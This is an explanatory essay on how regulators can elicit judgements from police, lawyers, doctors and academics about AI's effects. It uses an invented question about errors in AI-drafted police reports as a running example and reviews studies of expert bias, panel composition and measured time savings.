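# How Regulators Can Consult Doctors, Lawyers, Police and Teachers About the Effects of AI

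## What regulators ask professionals about AI and how the answers can go wrong

Public bodies consult experts when they have to make a decision before the data are available. They have done this on nuclear waste, earthquakes and climate change, and now do it on artificial intelligence. Much of the knowledge public bodies need about AI is held by domain experts, who are professionals in a field that uses AI, such as doctors, lawyers, police officers and teachers, rather than specialists in AI itself. These consultations often produce an AI impact assessment, a documented judgement of what an AI system, or a class of systems, will do to people, services and rights. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) traces the demand for such assessments to the European Union's AI Act, which requires one on fundamental rights before a public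 body deploys a high-risk system, and to the international standard ISO 42001 and a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let police forces buy an AI tool that drafts incident reports. It first asks how many of 1,000 reports drafted with the tool, and that officers have checked and filed, will contain an error that matters to the case. An error matters if correcting it would change a decision about charges, detention, a plea or a verdict. This is a target question, meaning one that the regulator wants answered and whose true answer nobody yet knows. The question is invented and will serve as the running example.

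Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, sells a product called Draft One that turns body-camera audio into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign. Police departments in Michigan were still considering it in autumn 2026, according to the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). GeekWire reported that prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, saw an AI-drafted report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes an AI-generated witness statement that said a woman had average height and brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. An invented description like this may be harmless in some cases but could decide one in which identity is disputed.

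### Who could answer, and what they stand to gain or lose

Officers were at the scene, so they know best what a draft leaves out. Axon's Draft One works from a transcript, so it misses any object that nobody mentions aloud. But officers also want less paperwork, and that affects what they notice. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for justice professionals, the criminologist Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina recalled Axon's claim that the tool would save 82% of report-writing time. His randomised trial found no saving, yet about half of the officers who had used the tool told the researchers that it had saved them time. Officers also take a risk when they use it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy chief of police, said one of the worst outcomes would be an officer telling a court that the AI wrote the report and the officer merely signed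 it.

Officers may also misjudge the errors in AI-generated reports. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in such a report can distort people's memory of the incident. An officer who checks a draft against memory may therefore miss errors because the draft has changed what they remember.

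Prosecutors read reports from many officers and need cases that survive a trial. The King County office refused AI-written reports in 2024, and its spokesperson told FOX 13 Seattle that the aim was to make sure cases "hold up in court". An office that has already charged people based on such reports has a reason to defend them, since a high error rate would reopen its own cases.

Defence lawyers can use errors in AI-drafted police reports to help their clients. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes weak points they can challenge, and an official estimate that 200 in 1,000 such reports contain errors would help every client whose case depends on one. Defence lawyers also see a skewed sample, because few people reread a report that nobody disputes.

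The vendor knows the software best, though it also has the most money at stake, and even it may not be able to supply the number. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that Draft One kept neither its draft nor the edited versions, so there was no record of which words the AI wrote. California has since passed a law requiring departments to keep the first draft, as EFF had wanted.

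Academics are probably the most neutral source on this question. They still depend on police agencies for access, though, and a finding that contradicts a vendor gets more attention than one that confirms its marketing. Their expertise also tends to be narrow. In a later experiment, Adams et al. gave 80 reports from the trial to 92 experienced police supervisors without telling them which ones involved AI. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy, but they could not tell the two kinds apart and approved both at the same rate, about 22%. This is good evidence that the tool does not improve accuracy, but it does not show how many errors the reports contained, because the supervisors gave their impressions of accuracy and did not compare the reports with the footage.

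Most of these interests are either professional stakes or financial ties. A professional stake is what an expert's occupation or specialty could gain or lose from the answer, apart from any payment. A financial tie is pay, shares, research funding or another benefit that links an expert to a firm affected by the decision. Defence lawyers have a professional stake in the report question, while a criminologist with a grant from the vendor would have a financial tie.

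Answers about machine-generated evidence in American courts recently matched the respondents' interests in this way. A proposed Rule 707 would have required such evidence to pass the reliability test for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert witness. The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, contain two opposing letters on whether the problem exists. The Justice Department, whose prosecutors rely on such evidence, called it "a largely hypothetical concern" and pointed to the lack of cases in which the existing rules had failed. Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defenders in Idaho, wrote that "this issue is occurring now". She said trial judges settle these disputes without written opinions, so a search of reported decisions would miss them.

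Both sides may have been sincere, since each described what it sees from its own place in the system. But the Department also explained its stake in its letter. A party that uses one tool in many cases could lose a single ruling on that tool and then face that ruling everywhere. The committee has seats for both the Department and a federal defender, so it heard the disagreement directly, but nobody had a count that could settle it. In June 2026 the committee above it returned the proposal for revision and further study, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

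### Why counting is not enough

Where a measurement exists, it deserves more weight than professionals' opinions, as the officers' belief about saved time shows. But for most of what goes into an impact assessment, no measurement exists yet, or the existing one is of something slightly different, so regulators still need to ask professionals.

Part of the trouble is that AI tools change quickly. Adams told the broadcaster KQED that his trial of Draft One "is in one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". A department that buys the tool two years later buys different software. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports invented content in the first phase of a British pilot of AI-written witness statements, but by then the developers were already working on version 2. The regulator then has a sound result about a system that is being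 replaced, and somebody has to judge how much of it applies to the new version.

Some effects also appear too late for a trial of the tool to detect. Quinn expects officers to check drafts carefully while the tool is new and then grow complacent. A homicide may take a year to reach court, and no one learns until then how well the officer remembers an event that a machine wrote up. A six-month trial of the tool is too short to show either effect, and an assessment that the law requires before deployment has even less evidence to draw on.

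*From Weapons to Events* (2026), an evaluation of AI on police video, points out that evaluators have judged police AI tools on acceptance and time saved, but not on whether the output is true to the evidence. Police departments can seldom check this themselves because most have no AI expertise on staff, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes. To measure it, someone would have to compare a large sample of reports with the footage and case files, and repeat the work after every major update. A regulator should pay for some of that work, but it will still need judgement for the rest.

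### Estimates of fact and judgements of value

"How many of 1,000 reports will contain an error that matters?" is a question of fact. Finding the answer may take years, but an expert who said 50 can then be compared with one who said 300. "How many is too many?" is a question of value. Two experts may agree on every fact about the tool and still disagree about whether to accept ten such reports or none, and no later count will prove either of them wrong. Most techniques for improving expert judgement depend on scoring answers, which is possible only for questions of fact.

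Professionals can reasonably have opinions on the second kind of question, but their training gives them less of an advantage there, and the people whom the errors would hurt have at least as good a claim to be heard. A workshop on British policing shows how separate the two kinds of question can be. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 15 police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to rate 13 uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk. Every group that returned a rating for predicting who will reoffend marked it unacceptable. These groups objected to the premise of the tool and said little about how well it was built, so neither a more accurate version nor a good estimate of its error rate would have answered their objection.

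Many consultations mix the two kinds. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, collected 761 responses on the rules for medical AI. One question was how the current framework affects innovation, with options from "too loose (risks patient safety)" to "too restrictive (stifles innovation)". In the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), 77% of patients and members of the public chose one of the two loose options, as did 52% of health professionals, while 65% of industry respondents chose one of the two restrictive ones.

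Those gaps could come from different knowledge of how often the tools fail, different views on how much risk a faster rollout is worth, or self-interest. The survey item cannot separate these explanations because each option combines a factual claim with a judgment about it. The figures can only describe views, which is how the MHRA presents them. A regulator that wanted an estimate would have to ask for one, such as how many patients in 10,000 a given tool will wrongly send home.

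### Random error, bias and capture

Suppose, again as an invention, that the true answer to the report question is 60 in 1,000, and that experts err in two ways. Each has a private error, too high for one and too low for another, with a standard deviation of 30. The whole group may also share a lean, *b*. If the private errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of *n* experts is

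*b*² + 30²/*n*.

If experts have no shared bias, averaging nine guesses cuts the typical error from 30 to 10, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 3. But if the experts are all police officers who, as a group, guess 20 too low, the average of a hundred guesses will be about 40, give or take 3, when the true answer is 60. Adding more officers reduces the random error but not the bias, so the average looks more reliable while staying about 20 too low.

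Adding people with the opposite lean helps less than one might hope. If an equal number of defence lawyers guess 50 too high, the combined average is about 75. That is closer to 60 than either group's average, but only because of the particular sizes of the two leans, which the regulator does not know. A panel can also share a lean that has nothing to do with interests. Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number or wording seen beforehand, whether or not it is relevant. If the briefing pack opens with the vendor's figure, the estimates of both officers and defence lawyers may drift towards it.

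A regulator is captured when its decisions are steered towards the interests of those it regulates or consults, or of whoever appoints its advisers. This differs from bias, which is a problem with the answers experts give. Capture can happen even when each expert is honest, because the steering may come from the choice of experts and questions.

The familiar form of capture is by industry, and it can happen without a bribe or even a consulting fee. Thousands of police agencies already use Axon's equipment, and EFF says the company uses those relationships to promote Draft One. A regulator that looks for officers who have used AI to write reports will mostly find Axon's customers.

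Capture by a profession happens when a regulator relies so heavily on one occupation that whatever is convenient for that occupation becomes the standard. Police officers, for example, could decide among themselves how many errors are tolerable, with no firm involved. A panel drawn only from the profession may also give excellent advice on how to introduce a tool without ever discussing whether to introduce it. Jorgensen and colleagues cite earlier work on a crime-mapping tool in which community members were more likely than domain experts to question the motivation for having the tool at all.

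The appointing government can also capture the process by choosing the members, writing the terms of reference or running the office that drafts the text. Such influence could enter the UK commission behind the call for evidence, though it is officially independent. The MHRA, which the commission advises, supplies its secretariat, and the MHRA's chief executive chairs one of its four working groups. The government had also already committed to making the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world. By early October 2026 it had accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026). None of this proves capture, and an agency has good reasons to staff a commission on its own subject. The government could have accepted every recommendation because the advice was sound, or because it stayed close to what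 the government wanted.

### Three ways to ask

Elicitation means getting a judgement from an expert, usually as a number with a range or a probability. Regulators can do it with a phone call, but the methods below give some structure to who speaks and how their answers are combined into one.

The Delphi method surveys experts in rounds, often remotely. Between rounds, they see the group's answers but not who gave them, and may revise their own. The result is usually the median answer in the last round or the share of the panel that agrees with a statement.

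Structured elicitation follows a fixed written procedure for choosing experts, asking them questions and combining their answers. The experts are typically a small, named group, and each gives their own estimate. In some versions they never see one another's estimates, while in others they compare and discuss them before estimating again. The organisers then combine the estimates using a rule, such as a plain average or one that gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

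An advisory committee is a group that a public body appoints to advise it, either permanently or for one task. Members usually meet, know who holds which view, and argue with each other. They produce one result by voting or by agreeing to sign a text.

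## How far specialists favour their own field, and what they know that others do not

All three methods begin with choosing whom to ask. For the report-drafting tool, a regulator could fill a panel with police officers, who know how reports are written but also want to spend less time writing them. It could instead choose people with nothing to gain, most of whom will know less. The drawbacks of each choice depend on how much a professional stake shifts an expert's answers and how much accuracy the expert's inside knowledge adds. Researchers have measured both, mainly in medicine, research funding and energy. None of these studies covered police officers, lawyers or schoolteachers, so a regulator of AI has to reason partly by analogy.

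### Doctors judging their own procedures

Panels that write medical guidelines often rate treatments using a formal consensus method, a set procedure for collecting and combining opinions, such as the Delphi method. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 52 studies of how a panel's make-up affects its ratings. Of these, 22 compared members of the same panel and 30 compared two or more panels. Doctors who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors did.

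That pattern fits self-interest, since the procedure contributes to the doctor's income and standing. It could also arise without self-interest, because doctors who perform an operation have watched patients recover from it, and those who came to doubt it have probably stopped performing it. The panels were rating appropriateness, which combines a forecast of what the treatment will do with a view on how much risk is acceptable, so there was no correct answer to show which doctors were closer. Specialty affects the ratings, but nobody can tell from these studies how much of the effect is error.

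Hutchings and Raine also found that people whose work is subject to performance criteria criticise those criteria more than outsiders do. If a regulator proposed to judge police departments by their errors per 1,000 reports, officers would therefore probably criticise the measure more than prosecutors would. Some of their criticisms will be valid, because officers know which errors come from bad audio or a witness who mumbled, and a panel without officers might never learn this.

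Specialty was the only characteristic of panel members for which Hutchings and Raine found much general evidence of an effect. Panels from different countries also differed, but without any clear pattern. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels that mix specialties because such panels can take account of a wider range of opinions. That is a sensible reason, but it does not show that mixed panels come closer to the truth.

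In *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines*, Norris, Burda and colleagues (2012) looked for the same effect in published recommendations. They recorded the specialties of the 178 doctors who wrote 12 guidelines, dated 2005 to 2011, on whether women aged 40 to 49 at average risk should have routine screening mammograms. Five of the eight panels that recommended routine screening included a radiologist, compared with none of the four that did not. Radiologists read mammograms for a living, so this looks like specialists favouring their own field.

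The statistical evidence is weak, however. The estimated odds of a pro-screening recommendation were 6.05 times as high with a radiologist on the panel as without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 to infinity (P = 0.14). A ratio of 1 would mean no association, so the data are compatible with radiologists making no difference, or even with their making the recommendation somewhat less likely. A direct comparison of the two proportions gave P = 0.05. If the five panels with radiologists had been distributed at random among the twelve, all five would have been among the eight pro-screening panels about 7% of the time.

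Two further results suggest that specialty matters. Primary care doctors made up 38% of panel authors where the panel recommended routine screening and 90% where it did not (P = 0.01). The odds of a pro-screening recommendation were also related to how much the lead author had recently published on diagnosing and treating breast disease (P = 0.02). But nobody assigned these doctors to panels at random, and a medical society that already favours screening may invite more radiologists. The specialties also differ in experience, since primary care doctors probably see more of the women whom a false alarm has frightened, while radiologists see the tumours that a scan caught early. Payments from manufacturers, which researchers have studied among drug advisers, would be an additional influence.

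Licensing boards let a profession make regulatory decisions as well as advise on them. In the United States, the boards that decide who may practise an occupation often consist mainly of people who already practise it. In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state dental board, which ordered people who were not dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates can claim a state's immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises the board. The Court was concerned that people in the dentists' position may confuse their own interests with the public's, though it did not question the dentists' good faith.

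Lawyers could be in the same position. If a committee of practising lawyers had to decide whether an AI system that drafts contracts was practising law without a licence, it would be ruling on a competitor. Its members would also know better than most people what goes wrong in a badly drafted contract. The dental case is about who must supervise such a board, and does not show how often boards favour their own profession or by how much.

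### Optimists and pessimists about technology

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, tested whether people who work on a technology think well of its prospects. The data came from two national Delphi surveys about future technology, one in Germany in 1993 and one in Austria in 1998. Respondents who rated their own knowledge of a subject more highly gave more optimistic answers about it. Among those who rated their knowledge highest, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realised and the chances of leading its commercial exploitation.

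Tichy thinks top experts are optimistic because they are personally involved and underestimate how hard it is to get an innovation working and widely adopted. Their optimism was greater for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. This is a problem for anyone asking about AI in public services, because much of a report-drafting tool's effect on a police department, for example, depends on organisational matters such as whether sergeants still read the reports closely in the second year.

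Hardly anyone could have checked the Austrian survey against events by 2002, so "optimistic" here probably means more hopeful than the other respondents, who might have been too gloomy. Tichy still accepts self-rating as a way to find knowledgeable people, but recommends mixing them with less specialised experts and with people from different kinds of employer.

In one study of nuclear power, the experts from industry were the most pessimistic about costs. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three elicitations from the United States and Europe on what nuclear power would cost in 2030. Industry experts expected costs 32% higher than comparable academics did, and public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher. The American experts' median expected cost was 22% lower than the Europeans'.

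People in the industry may be more pessimistic because they have watched plants run years over schedule, while academics may think more about the design on paper. Another possible reason is that an industry hoping for public money benefits from quoting high costs. The elicitations cannot settle which explanation is right, since 2030 has not arrived. A regulator could not have worked out the direction of the gap between the two groups' forecasts just by asking who stood to gain.

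People in industry may also be more confident in their estimates. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini) pooled 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, biofuels, bioelectricity, solar power and carbon capture. Each expert gave a middle estimate, a low figure that the true cost had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The paper treated a wider range between the low and high figures, relative to the middle estimate, as a sign of less confidence. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts by this measure.

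This finding needs some caution because the researchers attribute the 12% mainly to the nuclear experts, but a later passage in their manuscript contradicts this by describing the nuclear academics as less uncertain than their industry counterparts. In solar power the two groups hardly differed. In their best-case estimates, academics were more optimistic than industry about nuclear power and carbon capture, and more pessimistic about biofuels.

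How experts were asked affected the width of their ranges more than where they worked. Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post. Nemet and colleagues suggest that an interviewer can press an expert to imagine outcomes further from the first guess, though they acknowledge that experts who agree to a long interview may already be more open-minded. Wider ranges are not necessarily better. Experts' ranges are typically too narrow, but we cannot tell whether these were until the actual costs are known.

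They advise drawing on varied backgrounds, because nobody can tell in advance which groups will differ or in which direction. On the report question, a regulator should therefore not assume that officers will give low error counts. An officer who has had to defend an AI-drafted report under cross-examination may give a higher figure than any academic.

### A committee that prices its own profession's work

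The studies so far show that groups of experts differ, but they provide little evidence on how an interested group affects an actual decision, or whether the public body gains anything by consulting it. The best evidence on both comes from Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, which paid doctors about $70 billion in 2015. Medicare sets its prices partly by how much work each service takes, which it learns from the Relative Value Scale Update Committee (RUC), convened by the American Medical Association. Medicare can ignore the committee but usually accepts 85 to 90% of its recommendations each year, according to the National Academies' *Response to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2025).

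When a service needs a new price, the specialty society of the doctors who provide it surveys its members on how long the service takes and how demanding it is compared with a reference service. The society then proposes a value to the committee, most of whose members represent other medical specialties, and the proposal passes if two thirds vote for it. Committee members have some reason to resist inflated claims, because by law any increase for one service has to come out of the payments for others.

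Chan and Dickstein (2018), in *Industry Input in Policymaking*, examined 4,423 of these proposals from 1992 to 2013 to find out whether proposals do better when the proposers' interests resemble the committee's. They calculated what share of each specialty's activity came from each medical service. The more similar two specialties' mixes of services are, the more their interests align, because they gain and lose from the same price changes. For each committee member, they measured the similarity to the proposing specialty with the closest mix, then averaged this over all members to get a measure they call affiliation.

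High-affiliation proposals might get higher prices simply because they involve harder work. To deal with this, the researchers compared proposals within the same meeting and adjusted for which specialties perform each service. The remaining variation in affiliation came mostly from which specialties had joined a given proposal. As many as a dozen may be eligible for a typical service, but many stay out because they would have to pay for surveys and send people to the meeting. With these adjustments, raising affiliation by one standard deviation raised the price by 10%. The published version, Chan and Dickstein's *Industry Input in Policy Making* (2019), reports the same figure. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of affiliation raised the price by 17%.

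The favouritism looks real, and not just a result of the committee understanding the work of similar specialties better. Chan and Dickstein argue convincingly that better information should make prices more accurate, with no reason for them to be higher on average. Most of the variation also came from who was proposing, while the committee and its knowledge stayed much the same. But we cannot tell from the comparison whether the well-connected specialties were getting too much or the others too little, since nobody knows the correct price of a colonoscopy.

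Changing the number of seats would have made little difference. In a simulation that gave each specialty seats in proportion to its number of doctors, internal medicine went from an average of 1.5 seats to 4, but its revenue rose by less than 1%. Internal medicine was already doing well because surgeons also bill for office visits and so share an interest in their price. Emergency doctors, who bill under their own codes, would have gained 17% if every proposal had been given the same affiliation.

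A panel balanced by job title may still favour one side. A patrol officer, a police trainer and a prosecutor, for example, may all want the report-drafting tool to be acceptable. The regulator would do better to ask what each member would gain or lose from a high answer and from a low one.

Proposers brought less evidence when they were more closely affiliated with the committee. A one-standard-deviation rise in affiliation was associated with a 33% smaller survey sample per specialty and 41% fewer respondents. The difference in respondents was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of specialties behind the proposal.

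Chan and Dickstein explain this by separating two kinds of information. Hard information is evidence an outsider can check, such as a large survey of operating times. Soft information is hard to verify, such as a surgeon's sense that one operation is more difficult than another. Proposers facing a sceptical committee have a reason to pay for a bigger survey, because the committee will not take their word. Before a friendly committee they can rely on conversation, and its members can believe more of what they hear because both sides want similar things. A friendly committee therefore gets more soft information but less hard information.

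Private insurers negotiate their own prices, so their behaviour offers a test of whether friendly committees pick up useful soft information. When Medicare changed a price after a committee recommendation, private prices moved by about 0.89% for every 1% change, compared with 0.40% for Medicare's other price changes. Insurers also followed high-affiliation recommendations slightly more closely than low-affiliation ones, but paid somewhat less overall for the services concerned, as if correcting for favouritism. This suggests that insurers thought the committee's prices contained real information about the work.

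This evidence is indirect, and the part about affiliation rests on a small difference. One committee member told Chan and Dickstein that insurance administrators check prices informally with clinicians they trust, often friends who perform the procedures. If this is common, the insurers are consulting the same profession as Medicare, and their agreement with the committee is weaker evidence.

In the researchers' model, the cheaper hard evidence becomes, the less the government gains from a sympathetic committee. For police reports, a comparison of several hundred filed reports with the body-camera footage would be hard evidence, while an officer's sense of which small errors will cause serious problems in court is soft evidence. A regulator that can pay for the comparison should be more willing to put sceptics on the panel, because they will ask to see it.

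### Checking the committee against the clock

Operating times are the part of the committee's work that others can check. *Accuracy of Valuations of Surgical Procedures in the Medicare Fee Schedule* (Chan, Huynh and Studdert, 2019) compared the committee's times for common operations with those in a surgical registry. It found large errors for individual procedures but no systematic overestimate or underestimate. But *Surgical Procedure Time Comparisons* (Reid, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that several studies over two decades found that many surgical times in Medicare's fee schedule were longer than the real ones. The agency that runs Medicare also cites studies in which measured times were substantially shorter than those doctors had reported in the committee's surveys.

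Surgeons can be right on average about their own work. *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* compares surgeons' time estimates with the actual times for 759 operations. The estimates averaged 56.4 minutes and the operations 55.4, but the typical estimate was off by 12.3 minutes, or about 22%. Some surgeons estimated too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out. But the survey respondents who set Medicare's times may all have a reason to overestimate, because a longer time can mean a higher fee for everyone in their specialty.

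*Doing more for less*, an article on surgeons' pay for hernia repair, reports that Medicare cut the work values of about 7,700 services by 2.5% for 2026, partly because it judged that the committee's surveys overestimate times through low response rates and possible respondent bias. A uniform cut is a crude remedy. It lowers the average, which helps if the whole profession overestimates, but it moves any operation that the surveys undervalued even further from the correct figure.

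In an interview with Cheney (2025), *AMA Defends Committee That Helps CMS Set Physician Payments*, the committee's chair, Ezequiel Silva, argued that practising physicians are best placed to judge what a service requires, and that replacing the committee with a body that lacks their expertise could harm care. He also called the process transparent, since anyone may ask to attend meetings and the minutes are public. But according to the National Academies, members sign nondisclosure agreements and vote by secret ballot, and the survey data come out only after Medicare has made its payment rules final.

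The critics also have a stake. The National Academies panel came from the Academies' standing committee on primary care, and primary care gains when Medicare pays less for procedures, because the total it pays doctors is fixed. That does not make the panel wrong. Its main recommendation was to use measurements, such as time-and-motion studies and electronic health record logs, which would limit the influence of its own members' opinions as much as the surgeons'.

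### Reviewers who know the work and like it

There is no correct price against which to judge a committee's decisions. Decisions on research grants are easier to judge, because one can see years later which projects led to influential work. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) used this to separate insiders' knowledge from their preferences. It studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of active scientists score grant applications and the agency funds them largely in order of score.

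In a 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so simply comparing applicants who had related reviewers with those who didn't would confuse favouritism with merit. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and carry more weight than the temporary reviewers who join for a meeting.

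Li also needed to measure the quality of rejected applications. NIH applicants have often nearly finished their project when they apply, and many publish it even if they are rejected. Li matched the titles of applications to papers that the applicants published too soon afterwards for the grant to have funded them, and measured quality by the citations to those papers.

Committees favoured applicants in their permanent members' fields. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. But the committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when a permanent member knew the field. The correlation that Li uses to gauge this was more than 50% higher for such applicants. A reviewer who can judge quality helps good applications and hurts poor ones, whereas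 pure favouritism would help both.

The draft estimates that, on balance, the quality of funded research would fall by 2 to 3% if committees treated related applicants as strangers. The American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), gives about 3%. The published abstract makes the more guarded claim that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The evidence therefore favours keeping insiders by a modest margin.

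Even that margin depends on how one measures quality. Citations come largely from scientists in the same field, who may share the reviewers' tastes, so they can overstate the quality of work in a fashionable field. Li also told the American Economic Association that a clubby field may put off students from minorities or rural institutions before they apply. Citations cannot capture that effect, because people who never became scientists wrote no papers.

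Li's draft includes a model of when advice from an expert with a stake in the decision stops being useful. A reviewer tells a committee whether to fund an application, and the committee knows that the reviewer gets some private satisfaction from seeing the field funded. If this satisfaction is small, the reviewer recommends good projects and a few mediocre ones, and the committee benefits from listening. As it grows, the reviewer recommends more and more projects, until the recommendation no longer distinguishes good from bad and the committee is better off ignoring it. A regulator that asks a vendor whether its tool is accurate enough to sell is probably past this point, since the vendor will say yes whatever the facts are.

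### The arithmetic of interest and knowledge

These findings fit the earlier formula for the average of several experts, which also works for one. If an expert has a bias *b* and a random error with standard deviation *s*, squaring the total error gives *b*², the square of the random error, and a cross term that averages zero. The expected squared error is therefore

*b*² + *s*².

The earlier example gave every expert the same random spread, but the point of asking insiders is that theirs may be smaller.

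In the invented report question, the true answer is 60 in 1,000. An academic who has no bias but knows little about report writing might have an *s* of 20, giving an expected squared error of 20² = 400. An experienced officer who wants the tool might know far more, with an *s* of 8, but lean 10 too low. The officer's expected squared error is 10² + 8² = 164, less than half as large. With these numbers the regulator should ask the officer, unless the officer's lean is more than about 18.

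If the regulator asks four people and averages their answers, the variance of the average is a quarter of one person's variance, provided their random errors are independent. The bias of the average is the average of their biases. The last row of the table is for a panel of two officers, who lean 10 too low, and two defence lawyers, who know as much as the officers but lean 10 too high.

| Who answers | Bias of the average | Variance of the average | Expected squared error | Typical error (square root) |
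|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral academic | 0 | 400 | 400 | 20 |
| One officer | −10 | 64 | 164 | 12.8 |
| Four neutral academics | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Four officers | −10 | 16 | 116 | 10.8 |
| Two officers and two defence lawyers | 0 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Four academics slightly outperform four officers, although one officer easily beat one academic. Averaging helps the academics more because all of their error is random. It doesn't reduce the officers' shared lean, because if every estimate includes a lean of −10, so does the average. Officers are the better panel up to three people, and academics are better beyond that. With a hundred people on each panel, the academics' expected squared error is 4, while the officers' is still above 100.

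The mixed panel does best by a wide margin because it keeps the insiders' knowledge while their biases cancel out. This result depends on two assumptions that a real regulator could not take for granted.

One assumption is that the biases are equal and opposite. If the defence lawyers lean 30 too high and the officers 10 too low, the average is 10 too high and the expected squared error is back at 116, the same as for the four officers alone. If the lawyers lean too high by less than 30, the mixed panel does better. The biases therefore don't have to cancel exactly for mixing to help, but the groups do have to lean in opposite directions, and judging by the energy studies, nobody can be sure of that in advance. Two groups that both overrate the technology will not correct each other, even if their jobs are very different.

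The other assumption is that the random errors are independent. Experts who read the same trade press or attended the same vendor demonstration will tend to make the same mistakes. If *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance of the average of *n* people is

*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With a correlation of 0.3, the four academics' expected squared error rises from 100 to 190. Adding more academics can bring it down towards 120 (0.3 times 400) but no lower, because averaging doesn't remove the error they all share, just as it wouldn't remove a shared bias, even though nobody gains from that error. The mixed panel's expected squared error also rises, from 16 to about 30, but is still much lower than the academics'.

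All of this uses numbers that the regulator would not have. The regulator could still compare the two groups' averages before combining them. If the officers' average was 50 and the defence lawyers' was 70, the gap of 20 would be a fair sign that at least one group was leaning, but it would not show which. The truth could be 60, or 50 with the officers right, or 90 with both groups too low. To find out, the regulator would need some reports for which it already knew the answer.

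## What doctors, lawyers, police officers and teachers expected of AI, and what was measured

To learn which way a group's judgments tend to err, a regulator needs questions with known answers. For AI, the closest substitute is a small number of cases in which practitioners said what a tool did, or would do, and researchers measured roughly the same effect. Most of these cases concern time, because a computer can log minutes more easily than it can spot errors in a report. An officer may judge time badly and errors well, so these cases are only a partial guide to how well officers judge errors in reports.

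### Police officers and AI-drafted reports

Axon's claim that Draft One cuts report-writing time by 82% came from the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Ian Adams thought the number was flimsy because it relied on officers' own reports of time saved. A year after the launch, Axon's *More time for what matters* (2025) estimated that officers had saved 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each, apparently based on a survey that users fill in. Axon also reported that the average time per report in Leon County, Florida, fell from 24.6 minutes to 9.46, and that Fort Collins now claimed a saving of 67%.

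KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write* gives the average time to write a report in Fort Collins as 8 minutes with the tool and 23 minutes without it. But officers who can choose when to use the tool may choose it for simple incidents, in which case the averages would differ even if the tool saved no time.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which officers did not have that choice. In May 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, either to use Draft One, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, or to write reports as usual. The department's records system logged when officers opened and submitted each report, which gave the time for 755 reports. The researchers had registered their method of analysis in advance. They also ran extra analyses without the longest reports, because a few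 stayed open so long that they distorted the average. The intervals below are calculated from their estimates and standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without the tool (minutes) | Change with the tool (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111 | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 | 0 | −3 to +4 |

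The first row alone is consistent with Axon's claim, because cutting 111 minutes by 82% would save 91 minutes, which is within the interval. The interval in the second row allows a saving of only about 4 minutes in 47. Dropping long reports is a little risky, though, because the tool might have shortened exactly those. Adams and colleagues therefore also analysed the logarithm of the time, which keeps every report but gives the extreme ones less weight. By that measure, officers with the tool were about 2% faster, with an interval from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. The trial therefore rules out savings near 82% in this department, but it could have missed a saving of 10%.

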